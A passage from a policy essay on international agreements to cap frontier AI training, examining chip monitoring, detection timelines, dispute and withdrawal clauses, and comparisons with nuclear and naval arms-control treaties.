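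Daley separates the problems of detecting hidden clusters and accounting for training runs spread across several companies from efficiency gains. Better training methods let a legal run achieve more, so using them circumvents the ceiling without breaching it, and no inspector could prevent that.

### Why research is harder to see than data centres

Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They are as conspicuous as other heavy industry, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, civilian research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. AI chips therefore have high integration on Vaynman and Volpe's grid, while their distinguishability depends on what a treaty limits. If it limited only the number of advanced chips, inspectors could count them without knowing what they were for. A cap on training would require inspectors to tell one use from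 another, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Such a cap would move the chips towards the grid's dead zone, where agreements are hardest to reach.

AI research belongs there more clearly. A treaty might have to restrict it, because better methods would otherwise keep weakening the cap. But Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The experiments also look much like legitimate computer science, and their most valuable result may be an idea short enough to write on one page.

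Some conditions would help monitors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Scher suggests examining all training on large, monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory could still make discoveries, but it would risk exposure if it used those clusters to exploit its discoveries. Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the field, which also helps.

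The advantage of having insiders who can report a secret project may not last. Outsiders learned what happened inside Biopreparat mainly from defectors, and Scher likewise expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret AI projects. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and a project that needed chips but hardly any scientists would have few people who could report it.

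Some researchers would therefore limit the computing power used for research instead of the size of each training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies cap the share of their computing power used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in runaway progress driven by AI systems that improve their successors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any such restriction first requires audited reports of how companies use their chips, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Both proposals are for companies, and a treaty would also have to deal with governments that helped their companies deceive the auditors.

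### Which monitoring methods exist

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for monitors: checking that declared work is what its owner says it is, and checking that no large amount of undeclared work is going on. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence, three technical and three based on people, so that a state would have to defeat all six to cheat safely. The method in the last row of the table is from Scher and Thiergart.

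| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Some versions are already common | Protection against a state that has physical control of the chips |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Designs | Devices both sides trust, and a proven way to match the data to declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Basic sensors, but no complete system | Tamper-proof equipment and jointly trusted computers for repeating samples of declared work |
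| Whistleblower programmes | Working programmes in other fields | Protection for people who expose their own government |
| Interviews with staff | A precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention | A reliable way to tell when someone is lying |
| National intelligence | In use | Evidence that other countries can check for themselves |
| Visits to count and guard chips | Ordinary inspection methods | Governments' permission |

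Baker and colleagues think that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with a small, loyal staff. The report covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it offers little help with small research clusters.

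Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development, although inspectors with enough access to data centres could often do without advanced technology. One of their more promising ideas is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart also thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. In 2026 Scher still listed monitoring chip use among the methods that needed significant research.

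Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and found that countries nearly always inspected each other directly under two-party agreements, while treaties with many members used international inspectors almost half the time. For AI, they propose continuous remote monitoring in which unusual readings automatically trigger an on-site inspection, because governments are often reluctant to accuse one another. They also foresee a shortage of staff, since international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and leading AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

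### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Baker's 2023 study makes the most hopeful use of the historical record. Baker examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet missiles, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure and had grown out of a weaker one. Baker argued that suitable preparations could reduce the main difficulties of monitoring AI chips to a level that states had managed before.

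Governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Baker roughly calculates that inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear materials. The lack of legal precedents is also a problem, but a limited first system could ease it. Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

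"No known major failure" is weaker evidence than it sounds, since undetected cheating would leave the same record. The failures of the earlier systems are more relevant to AI than the successes of the later ones, because international nuclear inspectors originally concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for an AI agreement. Baker studied only large-scale training, and wrote before developers had shown with reasoning models how much they could gain by other means.

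Nuclear inspectors had time to learn from their mistakes, too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change so much within 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley doubts that better technology will necessarily bring an agreement closer. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and adds that AI helps inspectors infer more from whatever they receive. Even a simple series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. An opponent could combine the reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, or store them until better software could extract more.

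A government that fears this will release less data, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival's domestic critics can then use that uncertainty to demand more access, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did, which confirms the first government's fears. Better analysis can catch more violations, but it can also make each piece of data more dangerous to hand over.

The invented example from Coe and Vaynman's model shows how this could prevent a deal. With a prize of 3, the monitoring state needed a 16% chance of detecting cheating in each period, and the inspected state could safely allow up to 60%. Suppose better analysis of the same data lowers the safe maximum to 30%, while critics at home insist on at least 40%. The states could have agreed before the analysis improved, but now they cannot.

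Protecting secrets can raise the amount of checking that both sides will tolerate, as the covers that hid warhead designs did during New START inspections. Daley wants AI monitoring to meet a similar standard, which he calls filterability. The inspected country should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. No such safeguard could control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

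Baker and Daley therefore disagree less about history than about whether engineers can separate proof of compliance from the other information in the data. Daley proposes that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies start testing this now, in short cycles, before negotiators commit themselves. The tests would measure what a system detects and what other information it reveals.

Even if the tests succeeded, countries would still need a reason to agree. In Daley's own example, which is more modest than a capability ceiling, the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs so that neither surprised the other, but could continue the runs. He thinks even this is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that did expect that would have far more to gain from cheating, and the country in the lead would have little reason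 to accept monitoring at all.

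## Responding to a breach of an AI ceiling, and leaving it

Most weapons that earlier treaties limited took so long to build that even a slow government could respond. Japan began *Yamato* in November 1937 and commissioned it four years later. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still unfinished when the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it, six years after the United States found it. A developer can train an AI model in months and then copy it almost at once, so a government that discovers a breach late may be unable to reverse it.

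### How much time a government would have

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. A 100-day training run would bring the total to a little over seven months, and a state that already had the data centre would need only the training time. By comparison, inspectors caught North Korea's false plutonium declaration within about a year, which was fast by historical standards, and Western governments needed more than 14 years to gain firm knowledge of Biopreparat.

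Scher and colleagues' draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 calculations and requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The more chips a state has, the faster it could exceed the training limit. The table assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

| Chips | Time to reach the limit (10^24) | Time to reach 100 times the limit (10^26) |
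|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

An unmonitored group of 16 chips would be too slow to matter unless training methods improved a great deal, but a data centre with 10,000 chips could cross the limit in three days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, had already used about four times as many calculations as the limit allows, so the limit was low enough that a run slightly above it would have added little danger at the time.

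A breach of an AI ceiling would be harder to undo than a breach of a naval limit. A navy can scrap a cruiser in front of witnesses, but nobody can prove that a state has deleted every copy of a model. Other governments could still target the chips needed to run the model, which are harder to hide than a file.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time there is to respond to a breach. In the model, two countries agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. The follower normally advances through its own research and by copying the leader. If it secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to draw level instead of six. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a later breach takes less time to succeed.

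With Gan's invented payoffs, a 32% chance of detecting a secret programme before the follower draws level is enough to deter cheating. Monitors can achieve that even if, on average, they would take much longer to find the programme than the follower would need to draw level.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to draw level | Slowest average detection time that still deters it |
|---|---|---|
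| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Faster detection costs more. In the example, monitoring that finds a secret programme in less than 18 months on average would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. The two countries can therefore sustain the pause for only about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it for almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, they could not start the pause.

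In the model, even a temporary lead is decisive, so the deadline looks firmer than it is. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the highest level of capability first. But governments would probably demand a better chance of detecting cheating than Gan assumes. At a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for at the start.

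Much faster monitoring would change these numbers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that report on compliance almost immediately. A state that broke the rules would then have perhaps a few hours to gain a decisive advantage. But this protection depends on the chips' owner being unable to tamper with them.

### Disputes and force in the draft agreement

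Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a state that suspects a breach would notify the accused state and an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser unsatisfied with the explanation could request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site. Once the Council approved, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours.

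Under these steps, inspectors would arrive after about six days at the earliest, and the articles set no deadline for the Council's decision. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no such machinery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists overreliance on states' own reports as one of the convention's weaknesses, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* also cites its limited means of judging violations.

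The draft agreement fills both gaps but repeats another of the convention's weaknesses. The Council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let the United States or China block a visit to its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation in the UN Security Council. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who propose automatic inspections, find that states have not used their right to challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspected violator. The draft would need something like those automatic inspections, since its two most powerful members are also the most likely to commit serious violations.

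An accuser who could not get an inspection could still act under Article XII of the draft, which lets any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. These are a last resort except in an emergency. The attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards.

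This answers Iklé's worry that the injured state will do nothing, but it creates a risk of war over a mistaken accusation. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do. A promise not to retaliate would mean little if either of them hit the other's data centres with missiles.

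### How to leave

Most arms treaties let a departing state keep whatever it has lawfully built, but the draft agreement does not. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making them. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
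| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No exit before the end of 1936; one notice ended the treaty for everyone |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | "Extraordinary events" |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | "Extraordinary events", explained to the UN Security Council |
| New START | 3 months | "Extraordinary events" |
| Draft of Scher and colleagues | 12 months | "Extraordinary events"; removal or disabling of chips |
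| Proposal of Finke | 4 months | "Extraordinary events" |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead, so the notice period matches the fastest known construction time, which is four months. Only about 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study have notice periods that short.

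The Washington Treaty's two-year notice period gave the remaining members more protection than Finke's four months would. Japan's rivals had seven years between its notice and the commissioning of the battleship *Yamato*. Once Finke's four months were over, the United States or China could immediately start a previously forbidden training run in data centres it already owned. Finke's notice period therefore suits a threat from an outsider much better than the departure of a leading member. Finke would allow no withdrawal if no outsider could realistically catch up.

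The terms Scher and colleagues propose cover the case of a leading member, but they may be too strict to work. A country that wanted to build more powerful AI would gain nothing by leaving lawfully, because it would lose its chips. It might prefer to cheat, or to leave without handing anything over. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips.

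Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), relies on similar devices. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, discussed the plan in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing. It could do so with a switch, or by bombing data centres that the other had built in a third country. The American ones would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

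Such measures are needed because the plan lets computing power grow while progress in software stops. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that the world would have 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. Progress after a collapse in 2033 would therefore be 25 times as fast as after a collapse at the start, and progress after a collapse in 2040 about 600 times as fast. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* likewise describes the breakdown of a deal as a bigger and more underrated danger than a secret project.

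Switches could reduce this danger, but they create new ones. A government could disable a compliant rival's chips during an unrelated crisis. If one side had secretly learned to defeat the controls on its own chips, it would gain a lead while the other side was still trying to unlock its chips. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the third countries have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology.

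### When the restrictions should end

A state may also want to end an agreement because it has worked. Finke examined eight treaties or pairs of treaties, including the Washington Treaty, START and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none sets conditions for ending once its aim has been met. Some have an expiry date, and most set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. This gap matters more for an AI ceiling meant to gain time for safety research than for a ban on germ weapons, which nobody expects to become safe.

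Finke judges possible conditions for lifting a ceiling mainly by whether they track the real danger, then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily others can check them, and whether they have a precedent. Simple conditions tend to track the danger poorly. A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last years preparing for a race, as Japan did when its designers started work on *Yamato* in 1934. A period without AI accidents shows little about the danger of more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an accident on purpose.

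A panel of experts could instead decide when the risk was low enough, but governments may disagree with the panel about which risks matter most. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their limits, including years of success in solving problems of AI control and a broad consensus that the methods work. They do not specify how to measure either.

Finke proposes a ceiling that would take effect at once and last five years, while a new organisation drafted the conditions for raising it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the ceiling for two years or let it end. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what limits they needed. One weakness is that a government that wanted the ceiling to end could reject every set of conditions and then refuse an extension.

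### An escalator clause for AI

The escalator clause of 1936 let navies exceed their limits in response to a country outside the treaty. An AI ceiling could include a similar right. Members worried about an outsider could then raise the limit together and keep their inspections, instead of leaving one by one under Finke's withdrawal clause.

A higher AI limit is hard to reverse. When the naval powers raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, a navy still needed years to build a larger ship and could have cancelled it if the suspicion about Japan had proved false. Once developers had trained models at a higher AI limit, lowering it again would not remove those models. The first step above the old limit could also be very large, because developers could use computing power that had accumulated while it was in force.

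The evidence would probably be no better than in 1938, when the three governments took Japan's silence as evidence. An AI company that wanted a higher limit would have a strong incentive to exaggerate foreign progress. Scher and colleagues offer no right to match an outsider, because they think superintelligence would endanger everyone, no matter who built it. They would instead pressure the outsider to stop.

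An escalator clause might help stabilize a modest agreement meant to keep rivals at a similar pace. It would more likely undo a ceiling meant to prevent certain systems from existing, unless members first had to prove that an outsider had exceeded it and agree on a small increase.

### Objections to the comparison with arms control

An extra 2,000 tons gave a cruiser thicker armour but could not decide a war, whereas a lead in AI might be decisive if AI systems quickly improved their successors. North Korea's first bombs are therefore a closer, and discouraging, comparison than *Gorizia*. The Kokotajlo interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, counters that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states can declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But a strict ceiling would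 stop the open projects from advancing, so a secret one could eventually overtake them even if it progressed slowly. One per cent of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips is also about 200,000, although they would have many different owners.

Private companies hold most AI technology. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which governments developed and guarded closely. Governments are also reluctant to impose strict rules that might slow their own countries' companies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a similar warning from Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison that companies competing for the lead may undervalue national interests.

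Privately owned facilities can still be inspected. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The harder problem is political, because AI companies can lobby against a limit in a way that Soviet missile factories could not.

AI also has far more civilian value than most of the weapons that states have agreed to limit. McNamara mentions better medicine and cleaner energy, and notes that others can easily copy many AI systems once someone has paid for the innovation. The draft agreement answers part of this objection by letting members keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, for example for medical diagnosis. Only members could buy AI chips, which would give other countries a reason to join. But the longer a ceiling lasted, the more benefits people would miss from more capable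 systems.

Agreement on equal limits may be just as hard. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up that lead. China might view an agreement that preserved the lead the way Japan viewed the six-tenths ratio. Equality would also make cheating more dangerous. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

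Negotiations may also be too slow. McNamara notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. McNamara suggests that, as an interim step, one power restrain itself and try to persuade others to follow, and thinks the European Union is most likely to go first. But the EU is behind in AI, so its restraint would offer little to the United States and China. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits and recommend starting with measures to make military AI research more transparent.

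### What favours an AI limit

Governments could control the supply of AI chips more easily than the supply of microbes or ordinary factory machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all such processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they use. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

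This advantage applies mainly to new chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail if dangerous training needed less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. At the speed assumed earlier, a site half that size could reach the draft agreement's limit in about six days.

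The danger may also deter the violator itself. Soviet germ weapons mainly threatened other countries, despite the deaths in Sverdlovsk, whereas a government that lost control of an AI system would be among the victims. This would make cheating less attractive and could lead scientists on a secret project to report it out of concern for their own safety. But the danger deters only leaders who believe in it, and McNamara notes that some experts see little hard evidence that AI threatens human survival. A leader who trusted his own scientists to keep control might consider only the benefits.
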